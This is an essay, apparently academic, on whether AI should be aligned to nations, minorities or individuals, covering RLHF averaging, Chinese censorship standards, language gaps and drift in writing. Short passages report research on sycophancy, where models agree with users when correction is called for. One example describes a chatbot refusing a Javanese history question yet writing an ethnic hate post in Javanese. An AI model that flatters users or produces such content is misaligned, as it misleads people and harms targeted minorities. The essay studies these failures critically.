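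People inside the country can also make the complaint about outsiders. A Breton speaker could say about Paris much of what Mensch says about Silicon Valley, and Indigenous peoples have a stronger version of the complaint. Margalit and Raz's description fits many religious and ethnic groups as well as nations. Margalit and Raz reserve the right of self-government for groups that form a substantial majority in some territory. That restriction makes sense for states, which have to govern everyone in one place, but less sense for chatbots, which can treat two neighbors differently.

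### When the state doesn't answer to its people

In 2023, China's internet regulator required AI-generated content to embody "core socialist values" and not undermine national unity, in the wording Gardels quotes. The Chinese state can set and enforce a default, but the argument from accountability gives it no authority over that default, because people cannot hold a government to account if they cannot remove it or safely criticize it.

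The argument from self-determination doesn't support the government either, because it gives authority to a people. Yew and colleagues recall that sovereignty belonged to monarchs until the revolutions of the eighteenth century transferred it to the people. A ruler who invokes national sovereignty to silence citizens is relying on the older meaning. Yew and colleagues also cite Jiang and Belli's warning that projects presented as digital sovereignty may often disguise an ambition to tighten control.

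A nation's public may agree with its government. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel (2020) allows in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that members of a non-liberal society may endorse the same principles for their own different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. An AI system aligned to such principles would largely avoid imposing values on anyone. But the principles need that endorsement, and in Gabriel's view, governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to decide how it uses AI. Where criticism is dangerous, it is hard to tell from surveys whether people support the government or are just being cautious. A chatbot that repeats the government's position to everyone could even help create the agreement that the government cites in its favor.

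Kai-Fu Lee, a leading Chinese AI entrepreneur, told Gardels that different cultural zones will censor different things. That may be true, but the zones also differ in who can object to the censorship. An American who finds a chatbot too cautious about race can publish the complaint or start a competitor.

Defenders of the nation therefore have to limit their argument to states that answer to their people. The people of an autocracy have an especially strong case for controlling the system themselves, because they chose neither their government nor the foreign company that might otherwise decide.

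### The minority that always loses

Even in a democracy, majority voting can leave the same people losing every time. Suppose a country settles ten contested defaults by majority vote, and each vote divides the public 60 to 40. If people's opinions on the ten subjects are unrelated, the average person wins six votes, and only about one person in 10,000 loses all ten (0.4 to the tenth power). But if a religious minority of 15 percent disagrees with the rest of the country on all ten subjects, its members lose every vote and can expect to lose the next ten too.

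Lani Guinier, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) that majority rule is fair when majorities shift, so that today's losers can hope to win later. When the same group always wins, the losers have little reason to accept the result. Guinier once showed her four-year-old son a magazine puzzle in which four children wanted to play tag and two wanted to play hide-and-seek. The boy said they would play both, one after the other.

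In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano explains why a permanent minority has a complaint even if the majority respects its basic rights. He argues that democracy has authority because it publicly treats citizens as equals. People who lose on nearly everything live in a society that others have arranged to suit themselves, and they cannot see it giving their interests equal weight. If Christiano is right, members of such a minority need to get their way sometimes, as well as have their basic rights protected.

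Majority rule is harder to justify for a chatbot's answers than for legislation. A country either lets same-sex couples marry or it doesn't, so one side has to lose, but a chatbot can give two people different answers at the same moment. Anyone who defends a single national default therefore has to explain, subject by subject, why people in the minority can't override it. Equal treatment justifies a uniform answer about benefit claims, but not a uniform view on whether a woman should welcome her brother's marriage to a man.

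### The case for the individual

Overrides for minorities would still leave out people who disagree with their own group. Supporters of aligning AI to individuals want to include them as well. They argue that only persons have interests, that values differ within any group, and that AI systems can now adapt to each user. If so, the system should follow the user, and a group's values should matter only as far as the user shares them.

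Normative individualism is the claim that only persons ultimately matter. It rules out sacrificing every citizen's well-being to the nation's greatness, but it allows claims on a nation's behalf as long as they rest on what people gain or lose. Margalit and Raz meet this condition because they value self-government for what it does for a group's members. Both sides can accept normative individualism, so it can't be used to choose between them.

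There is strong evidence that values differ within groups, including groups other than countries. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on subjects related to gender. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases, although this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. A more informative measure is agreement within groups, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement on which responses were toxic was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Average ratings also differed between groups, with men rating the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did.

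Because of these disagreements, a group label is a poor guide to what a member thinks, but individuals don't necessarily have one settled set of values for a system to follow either. Gabriel notes that individual preferences are often inconsistent too, and change depending on how a choice is described. A student may want an essay written for them tonight and also want to be able to write essays themselves. Kirk and colleagues therefore don't promise that a personalized model will do what its user would endorse on reflection.

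Whether systems can adapt to each user depends on the information they have. An ordinary language model estimates the probability of the next word from the words so far, p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁). Kirk and colleagues define personalized alignment as also conditioning on the user, p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is user i. We could write national alignment in the same form, with a single term C for the country in place of Uᵢ.

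For a new user, the system has nothing to put in Uᵢ. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of Kirk and colleagues' argument, calls this the "cold start" problem and mentions two possible solutions: sorting users into like-minded groups and borrowing from similar users. Both go back to treating the user as a member of a group, now through a statistical guess that the user may never see. Alternatively, users could describe themselves, but this takes effort. Kirk and colleagues worry that minorities would have to do more of this work, because the defaults fit them worse. Describing oneself can also be dangerous. A chatbot can adapt to the brother only if it learns that he is gay, and in some countries that information could put him in prison.

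### Goods that nobody can secure alone

Even perfect adaptation would leave some interests unprotected. Suppose that each of the million or so speakers of Estonian would gain 1 unit of convenience by using a chatbot in English, where it works slightly better, but that each switch makes Estonian a little less useful, so every speaker loses 0.00001 units. Anyone who switches gains almost exactly 1 unit from their own decision. If all million switch, each person still gains 1 unit of convenience but loses 10 units because Estonian has become less useful.

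The numbers are invented, but a small language can decline in this way without anyone wanting it to. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume called goods like a living language participatory, because their value lies in taking part in them with others. One person's loyalty to Estonian changes almost nothing, so personal settings can't protect such a good, but a ministry can protect it by paying for good Estonian models and making Estonian the default in schools. Defenders of the individual should accept policies like these, and normative individualism gives them no reason to refuse, because individuals bear the losses.

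The concession has limits. The same reasoning supports Breton in France as well as French, so it favors languages and not nations as such. It also doesn't extend easily to opinions. Some conservatives would say that a shared understanding of marriage is another good that nobody can secure alone. But devout people can keep their understanding of marriage when their neighbors hold a different one, whereas they can't speak a language with neighbors who have given it up.

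### Flattery, isolation and harm to others

Personalization can also work against the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They generated 3,298 messages for 953 invented users, each designed to get a model to agree with that user, and tested 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A past conversation with a different invented person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The models therefore seem to respond partly to personal material itself, whether or not it fits the user.

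Each test had only one message and one reply, so the results don't show what months of conversation with a real person would do. Personalization without flattery also seems possible. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in others. It recommends that in political discussions a model recognize the user's views and introduce other perspectives when appropriate.

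Respecting a user's values is different from flattering the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put claims grounded in faith or values in a separate category and don't mark them true or false. A chatbot that helps the devout sister think about the marriage within her faith isn't flattering her. It would be flattering her if it agreed that nearly everyone in the country shares her view, when four in ten do not. A national default can also flatter, by telling a country's people what they like to hear about its history.

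The evidence that personalization isolates people is weaker. Kirk and colleagues fear that personalized models will confirm people's biases and push societies toward polarization, but they base this mainly on studies of social media, news and recommendation systems. A chatbot could narrow what people hear more than a news feed does, because it can answer every objection in the user's favor. It could also broaden what they hear if its makers required it to. *Personalisation within bounds* suggests that even a personalized model could be required to present several viewpoints on contentious questions, such as whether to legalize cannabis.

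Harm to other people sets a firmer limit on personalization. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a user who adapts a model to produce misogynistic comments at scale. A less obvious case is an official who personalizes the assistant that helps assess business permits. If the official thinks women shouldn't run businesses, personalizing the assistant to that view will harm women who apply.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control to prevent such harms. The law sets the first limits, companies add their own, and users choose freely within both. This puts the state above the user, which is reasonable for child abuse material but less so in the 67 countries that criminalize consensual same-sex activity, where the law might forbid the conversation the brother needs. Kirk and colleagues mention international rights frameworks alongside national law, but they don't explain which should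 win when the two conflict.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that rules about harm can settle what each party may ask of an AI system, but somebody still has to choose the rules. It proposes choosing them through a fair process of social deliberation whose results people actively endorse.

### Neither the majority's opinion nor the user's taste

That answer belongs to a third position, which holds that AI should be aligned with neither majority opinion nor personal taste. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that strong majority support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just. People's preferences are evidence about what an AI system should do, but they may rest on misinformation or on habits formed under oppression.

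In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this position into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that aligning AI with human intentions, or with the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and doesn't justify the system's operation to the people it influences. They would instead align AI to principles that come from fair processes and that people with different beliefs could accept.

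We can apply the idea to the sister's question by asking what each party could fairly ask of the chatbot. She can ask for a truthful account of the law and room to think within her faith. Her brother, who isn't in the conversation, can ask not to be described as sick or shameful. Her religious community can ask that its teaching be stated accurately. The government can ask that the law not be misstated, but it has no obvious claim to her silence on the subject. A single answer could meet all these requests, and it would match neither a poll nor her own opinion.

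When claims conflict, the process needs a way to choose between them. Gabriel considers asking what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position. Neuman notes that the result depends on how people treat risk. Suppose a default benefits 85 percent of the population and burdens 15 percent. People who want the best average result should accept it unless the burden per person is more than about 5.7 times the benefit per person (0.85 divided by 0.15). People who want to protect whoever ends up worst off should reject it if any alternative has a better worst outcome. How the permanent minority is treated therefore depends on which aim people adopt, and the veil doesn't determine that.

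Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, distrust procedures and propose fixed standards instead. They would train AI to be competent within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it freely adapt its language and conventions. On legitimate disagreements, such as growth versus conservation, it should present the range of reasonable views. These standards govern the system's conduct, so they differ from a rights floor, which protects people.

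They argue, in part, that preferences are worse than we like to think. They report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections, and that 68 percent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. But these answers describe how things work, and the respondents may well resent it. A better example is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon call accepting a bribe on duty "never justifiable".

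Kazeev and Phan also argue that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, and that training on their preferences therefore produces flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. In a dataset from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable of two responses 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathered judgments from people in five countries to study diverse values. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, users of the public site Chatbot Arena favored agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favored the less agreeable response. The results seem to depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how, which gives some support to those who want a better process.

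The four standards also resolve fewer disputes than Kazeev and Phan suggest. A chatbot that called homosexuality an illness would fail on accuracy, but a person can believe that marriage should be between a man and a woman without any factual error or dishonesty. Kazeev and Phan want AI to refuse to endorse caste segregation, but if a country's law permitted segregation and courts applied that law predictably, none of the four standards would clearly forbid the endorsement. The refusal seems to require a principle of equal standing. Gabriel looks for such principles in human rights, and notes that rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance, and that rights to goods and services, which give more guidance, have less support.

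Defenders of fair processes also face a problem, because hardly anyone has run one. Kazeev and Phan warn that a negotiation among people who hold oppressive values might endorse those values. Steingrüber and Baum are more sympathetic to democratic approaches, but still think it would be seriously difficult to prevent illegitimate coercion through alignment. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that using a model to simulate the discussion instead currently falls short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. It also notes that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted actual discussion with the people affected.

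Supporters of the third position must therefore concede that someone has to convene the process and decide who takes part. For now, mostly states and companies are able to do that. In the imagined country, the conveners would have to decide before the first meeting whether the brother attends as one citizen among millions or as a member of the group whose marriages are being discussed.

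## What erasure is and how it happens

Erasure is the loss of a group's values from what a system says or can be made to say. Suppose the conveners finish their work, and the national default on marriage goes against the brother. The chatbot may still tell his sister that four in ten people in their country would welcome the wedding, and explain why if she asks. Erasure happens if the chatbot presents the majority's view as everyone's, or if it can't give a fair account of her brother's side even on request.

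These are separate failures, and we can test for them separately. We can test what a system says by default by asking it an open question many times and checking whether the group's view ever appears. We can test what it can be made to say by asking for the view directly, in the group's own language if it has one, and letting members judge whether they recognize the answer. If a view appears only on request, an adult who knows to ask for it can get it, but a fifteen-year-old who has never heard of it probably can't. "Loss" also implies a comparison, either with an earlier version of the system or with another system that people could use instead.

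People are erased only if a system stops conveying what they think, so some common complaints about chatbots fall short of erasure. A chatbot that accurately states a Catholic teaching and then argues against it still represents the Catholic view. People are outvoted when the default follows somebody else's preference, as happens to most Koreans on an average question in Lee and colleagues' survey, but the system may still convey their view. Unflattering descriptions can also fall short of erasure. An accurate history of a community may include a massacre that its members committed, and they may hate reading about it, but the history can still convey their values. A description becomes erasure when it replaces those values, for example when a system can produce only a stereotype of a religion that no believer would recognize.

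A group's values can be lost in four ways. Training can average them away, a rule can forbid them, the data can lack them, or users can drift away from them by accepting a system's suggestions.

### Averaging

Many developers post-train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The standard way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, in which r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers:

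P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If 80 percent of people prefer A, the ratio of e^r(A) to e^r(B) is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the gap between the rewards is ln 4, about 1.39. So far no information about the minority's preference has been lost, because the exact split can be calculated from the gap.

The loss comes when the developer trains the language model on these rewards. A model trained for reward alone would always answer A. This would happen even if people were split 51 to 49, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength b, the best possible result multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/b), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For our two answers, this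 gives:

final odds of A = starting odds of A × e^(ln 4 / b) = starting odds of A × 4^(1/b)

If the starting odds are equal, the final odds are 4 to 1 when b is 1, which matches the population. They are 16 to 1 when b is 0.5 and about a million to 1 when b is 0.1. The table shows how often the model would give the minority's answer in this case and in the imagined country, where 40 percent disagree with the majority about marriage.

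| Penalty strength b | Minority answer, if 40% prefer it | Minority answer, if 20% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.0001% |

Xiao and colleagues used all three of these strengths in their experiments. They stress that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better surveys would not remove it.

Starting odds are rarely equal, which adds another distortion. If the starting model gives A nine times as often as B, the final odds at b = 1 are 36 to 1, and the minority's share falls from 20 percent to less than 3. If it gives B nine times as often as A, the majority's answer appears only 31 percent of the time. If it never gives B, no reward can make B appear. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. When they compared pairs of answers from a small Llama model, the starting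 probabilities were often close to 0 or 1. They suspect this is partly because longer answers are less probable, whatever values they express.

The formula describes how often a model gives each answer, but a minority may not want those frequencies to match the population's split. Giving the minority's answer to one user in five at random would be a strange way to represent a minority. A single answer that reported both views might please both sides, and if it did, training would favor it. Averaging does the most damage when raters have to choose between one-sided answers, or when they dislike answers that cover both sides.

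The reward model can also fail a minority before this stage, when it learns from groups who want different things. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences. The paper also proves a minimum for how far the trained model falls short of what a given group wants. This minimum is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. If a group's preferences stay equally distinctive, shrinking its share from half of the feedback to 2 percent roughly doubles the minimum.

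In one experiment, 80 percent of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. The trained model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A review can easily be both positive and short, so the model could have satisfied the minority without disappointing the majority.

In another experiment, GPT-4 played users from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted both groups' choices about equally well, with 66.8 and 70.4 percent accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other by 10 to 1, accuracy was 71.6 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than chance. A developer could easily miss this, because if the test users had the same 10-to-1 mix, overall accuracy would be about 69 percent, the same as with equal groups.

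Chakraborty and colleagues propose a remedy called MaxMin. It sorts users into groups by their choices, learns a separate reward model for each group, and repeatedly trains the language model for whichever group is worst off. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. By the minority's standards, the model trained the ordinary way on a 10-to-1 mix won about 45 percent of the time, while the MaxMin model won between 56 and 60 percent. The majority's results did not get worse.

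Part of this gain probably came from the data, because MaxMin appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. The ordinary method with equal groups won 52 to 54 percent for the same minorities. The researchers also told the program to look for two groups, the right number. Nobody can give it the right number for a country, and a community with only a few members in the data could end up inside a larger group. Training for the worst-off group also provides no way to separate fair demands from unfair ones, such as demands for contempt toward another group.

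Xiao and colleagues address the problem at the later stage by replacing the penalty with a reward for variety, chosen so that the best possible result matches the reward model's split exactly. On one small model this produced gibberish, because nonsense is also varied. They then restricted the matching to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model, which reduced the mismatch by 29 percent on one model and 41 percent on another. However, this restriction could hurt minorities, because a view that was rare in the training text may fall below the probability threshold and be excluded along with the nonsense.

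Newer methods also try to preserve variety. Agarwal and colleagues, who built the PLURAL dataset, cite several from 2025 and 2026, including Diverse Preference Optimization, which rewards answers that are both good and rare. But variety doesn't guarantee representation, since a model could give ten different answers about marriage without including the one a particular community would give.

### Suppression by rule

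A rule can remove a view even if the view is common in the data and popular with raters. China has written such rules in detail. The wording Gardels quotes comes from the regulator's April 2023 draft. Several ministries issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) that July. The final version keeps the requirements on socialist values and national unity and covers services offered to the public in mainland China.

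What gets erased depends largely on who decides what undermines unity. For decades the Dalai Lama has asked for Tibetan autonomy within China, which the Chinese government treats as separatism. If a chatbot adopts the government's classification, it can't present autonomy as a legitimate position, even though many Tibetans hold it. Han Chinese and Tibetan users would get the same answer, but only the Tibetans might find their own community's view missing from it.

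The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) turns such principles into specific requirements. The national standard took effect in November 2025, and companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft it. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not use the source. The developer must also filter the text from sources that pass.

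A source can be an entire website. If 6 of every 100 pages on a Tibetan site break the rules, the developer has to give up the other 94, even if they are recipes and grammar lessons. Mandarin has plenty of websites to replace a lost one, but a smaller language may not. The standard also requires several sources for each language, which could encourage developers to look for more Tibetan text or to leave Tibetan out.

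After training, at least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Developers must also make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Conforming to "mainstream perception" favors the majority's view of a subject even when other views are legal.

The standard limits refusals, too. A chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out banned content, and it must answer all others. Counting only refusals on Uyghur and Tibetan subjects could therefore miss much of the suppression. A fluent answer that gives only the government's account of Tibetan history would pass such a test. A better test would compare the answers with what Uyghurs and Tibetans say, including those who can speak freely abroad.

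The written rules are better evidence of what the state wants than of what chatbots do. The standard's translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, say it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements while its AI companies compete so fiercely. They are clear about the aim, and explain in their introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET's translation of a related draft on training data, that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

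The list of banned subjects can also grow without any change to the AI rules, because these rules refer to whatever is illegal. China's law on ethnic unity, which took effect in mid-2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to instill ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) describe the law and expect AI to help enforce it, mainly through surveillance. The law could also affect chatbots, since a company is unlikely to let its homework assistant tell children things their parents may not.

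### Omission

Values can also be missing because a system never learned them properly. The usual cause is a shortage of text in a group's language, and post-training can make the problem worse. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues report in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that in languages with little data, reward models choose the better of two answers only 49 to 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Feedback that works in English is therefore mostly noise in these languages. Performance varies modestly between languages before alignment, and the gap widens sharply afterwards.

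Lucas and colleagues illustrate the result with Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers in Indonesia. A user asks a chatbot to explain the events of 1965 for a history class. That year the army and its allies began killing suspected communists, and at least half a million people died. The chatbot explains the events when asked in English but declines to discuss politically sensitive topics when asked in Javanese.

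In the other example, the chatbot is too helpful in Javanese. The user asks for a viral post explaining why an ethnic minority is taking over Indonesian businesses, and the chatbot refuses in English but writes the post in Javanese. Indonesians have used this accusation against their Chinese minority for generations, sometimes before riots. Javanese speakers therefore get more help with attacking a neighbor, despite getting less help with their own history.

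These single examples don't show how often either failure happens, but they do show that a refusal need not come from a political decision. If a government had ordered the refusal about 1965, we would call it suppression, but a model that cannot judge risk in Javanese could refuse in the same words. To tell the two apart, we can ask the same question in a language the system handles well. A rule about the subject should block the answer in that language too, whereas an omission should disappear, as it did in English.

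How well AI supports a language depends partly on state backing, not just on the number of speakers. Estonian has far fewer speakers than Javanese, but Estonia's government and schools use it, while Indonesia's work mainly in Indonesian. A national project with limited money will probably improve the official language first. Some groups develop language technology themselves, as Māori organizations have done in New Zealand.

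### Drift

Drift happens as people accept a system's suggestions and their own writing moves toward its style and content. If later models are trained on that writing, the group's values become rarer in the training data and eventually in those models' outputs.

The best-known evidence comes from a Cornell University study, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). In it, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English, three about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with a single key.

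The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians usually ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, but the model still influenced how they described it. One person writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions mentioned lamps, gifts, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", but not Laxmi. It described Diwali in terms that would suit almost any holiday.

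To measure the effect, the researchers trained a simple program to predict whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right for 90.6 percent of texts written alone and 83.5 percent of those written with AI. On the emails to the boss, where mentions of food and festivals couldn't reveal the writer's nationality, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always predicting "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time, since 36 of the 65 people who used the AI were Indian, so the AI's suggestions had removed most of the difference the program could detect in these emails.

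The two groups' texts became more alike, but the Indians moved toward the Americans' natural style more than the Americans moved toward theirs. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because the AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. The evidence that people changed their preferences is much weaker. Three Indians who received AI suggestions named sushi as their favorite food and none of those who didn't receive them did, while the share who chose Christmas barely differed (5 of 36 and 3 of 24).

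*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI always shifts writing toward Western styles. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote difficult emails to a supervisor, such as a refusal or a late request for leave, in their own languages. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. Without AI, the Japanese emails were more apologetic and deferential. With AI, both groups moved toward whichever draft they received. They moved farther when the draft didn't fit their own culture, so Japanese writers changed most with the direct draft and Americans with the apologetic one.

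The researchers chose the drafts to differ as much as possible, so everyday assistants probably have smaller effects. Everyone also wrote the unaided email first, so practice or fatigue may have affected comparisons with that email. Neither problem easily explains why the two groups responded most strongly to opposite drafts. If a national assistant writes in the style of the capital, the people whose style differs most from it may therefore change theirs the most.

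Both experiments are about writing, and people can write more direct emails without changing their values. But style and values are hard to separate when an apology expresses respect for a superior, or when an account of a religious festival leaves out worship. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha also cite an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with a model that favored one opinion shifted people's own views toward that opinion.

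Claims that AI has already made whole societies more uniform are less secure. Researchers often convert texts into lists of numbers called embeddings and measure how close these are. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) rechecked Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022. When they replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81 percent of the effect remained, which means that it mostly reflected a change in comment length. They also reviewed 31 studies that use such measures, and rated none of the one-time comparisons based on commercial embeddings, the kind the Cornell team used, as at risk of this problem. The Cornell texts were also similar in length. The evidence for a short-term effect on individuals therefore looks sound, but drift across a population remains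 a prediction.

### What national alignment adds

Whether national alignment erases minorities depends on what we compare it with. Almost any national default would look bad next to a system that represented every group well, but no such system is available. The practical alternative is usually a global model, and global models have left out some groups' values too. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) describes a study which found that post-training had unintentionally steered many models toward Western tastes and values. Michael Ryan, one of the study's researchers, recalled that when a Muslim user asked a chatbot to complete a sentence about going out to drink with friends, it suggested whiskey.

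Replacing a global default with a national one can help one minority and hurt another. Suppose we rate attitudes to divorce from 1 (never acceptable) to 7 (always acceptable). A global model is at 6 and the national average is 3. The country has a devout minority at 2 and a secular minority at 5. Moving the default from 6 to 3 reduces its distance from the devout minority from 4 points to 1, but increases its distance from the secular minority from 1 point to 2. An American chatbot might well represent the brother in the imagined country better than his own government's chatbot would, but it might not do the same for his devout neighbors.

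National alignment may also change less than either its supporters or its critics expect. Agarwal and colleagues cite research that found models built for particular regions to be "fluent but foreign", meaning they had learned the local language but still reflected American values. In the PLURAL experiments, telling a model only which country the user came from reduced its error by 1.4 to 6.3 percent, which could be due to chance. If a government sets its national default with a sentence in the system prompt, the effect may be too small to represent the majority or erase anyone.

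Suppression is the route to erasure most clearly linked to national alignment, because the state itself writes the rules, and the developer of a global model has no reason to follow them unless the state has power over it. The evidence comes mainly from the text of China's rules and supports few conclusions about democracies with strong protection for speech.

The claim that averaging erases minority views in national systems rests partly on inference. Shi and colleagues' filter, which deletes dissenting statements from a country's data before training, is direct evidence about one national method. The formula applies to any model trained the way it describes, whether the raters come from one country or many. But the MaxMin experiments used artificial groups, and the PLURAL team measured how well its models fit national averages, not how they treated minorities. A national rater pool could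 also serve some minorities better than a global one, since a group that makes up 15 percent of its country may be a tiny fraction of the world.

Global models have the same gaps, so national alignment doesn't cause omission, but it can leave those gaps in place while the official language improves. Drift toward a national style is an inference from experiments in which Indian, Japanese and American writers used models from American companies. The experiments didn't test minority writers using a national assistant.

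The closest thing to a direct test is Tan and colleagues' study of Singapore. Training on national survey data reduced errors for Malays and Indians compared with the untrained models, but widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. A national default that follows the average may help these minorities less, because their answers carry little weight in the average and the model has no information about which group it is answering for.

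## Legal pluralism: several legal orders in one country

The imagined country has a single law of marriage, so a chatbot aligned to the law can give the sister only one answer. Many real countries have more than one legal order in the same territory, which scholars call legal pluralism, so "what the law requires" can have several answers. In South Africa, for example, millions of people live by African customary law, as Mmusinyane (2009) notes in *The Role of Traditional Authorities in Developing Customary Laws*, although Parliament has passed statutes on many of the same subjects.

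### Law that the state grants and law that exists anyway

In *What Is Legal Pluralism?* (1986), the legal scholar John Griffiths argued against what he called legal centralism, the belief that only state law is law and that it should be the same for everyone. He distinguished weak pluralism from strong pluralism. Under weak pluralism, the state gives different groups different rules, as India does when it applies separate family laws to Hindus, Muslims and Christians. Under strong pluralism, a community has rules that its members treat as law whether or not the state recognizes them. Griffiths thought only strong pluralism was genuine, because under weak pluralism the state can withdraw the rules it grants.

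A developer who accepts only weak pluralism can look up every answer in the state's statutes and judgments, but taking strong pluralism seriously also requires finding out what people do, which government gazettes don't publish.

As Greenhouse notes, Griffiths drew on the work of the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore, who introduced the "semi-autonomous social field" in 1973. This is a group that can make rules and get its members to follow them but remains exposed to rules from outside. One of Moore's cases was the Chagga, who farm the slopes of Mount Kilimanjaro. After independence, the government declared that all land belonged to the state, but Chagga families kept passing plots from father to son, and kin and neighbors kept settling land disputes. Such a field is only semi-autonomous because everyone in it knows that a member who loses at a family meeting can still go to a state court.

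### Courts that kill law

In *Nomos and Narrative* (1983), the American legal scholar Robert Cover argued that communities constantly produce law, and more of it than a state can accommodate. Each community has a nomos, or "normative universe", made up of its rules and the stories that give them their point. When these laws conflict, the state's judges have to decide which counts. Cover called courts jurispathic because judges, backed by the state's force, "characteristically do not create law, but kill it".

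Cover thought a court could override a community's law but owed the community a weighty reason for doing so. The essay's main case concerned Bob Jones University, a Christian university that lost its tax exemption because it forbade interracial dating. Cover objected that the Supreme Court had ruled against the university by deferring to the tax authority, without committing itself to a constitutional principle of racial equality.

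Whether a system that gives one national answer also suppresses a community's law depends on who acts on the answer. If an official uses it to decide who inherits, the state enforces the system's choice as it would a judge's. The state doesn't enforce a public chatbot's answers, but the chatbot can still make a community's law harder to find. A relative may also consult it on the way to the funeral, before any court is involved.

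The idea of a nomos is also hard to apply. Brooks (2006), in *Let a Thousand Nomoi Bloom?*, complains that Cover gives us no way to recognize one or to settle which one a person belongs to. Cover described two pure types, one held together by shared commitments and the other by general rules that institutions enforce, but admitted that no real society fits either. Brooks asks what we can learn about actual law from such an analysis. Developers have the same difficulty with a user who is Zulu, Methodist and a trade unionist, because they can't use Cover's theory to decide whose rules a chatbot should give that person about a house.

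### Who inherits the family's land

Suppose a South African widower dies without a will. He owned a plot with a house on it in a township near Johannesburg, and the title deed was in his name. He leaves two daughters and a son. The elder daughter lives in the house with her children. Her brother says the plot is his because he is the only son. Her aunt says it belongs to nobody in particular, because it is the family's. The daughter asks a chatbot who inherits. (If the plot were on communal land, her father might have had only a right to use it, and the chatbot would need to ask about that first.)

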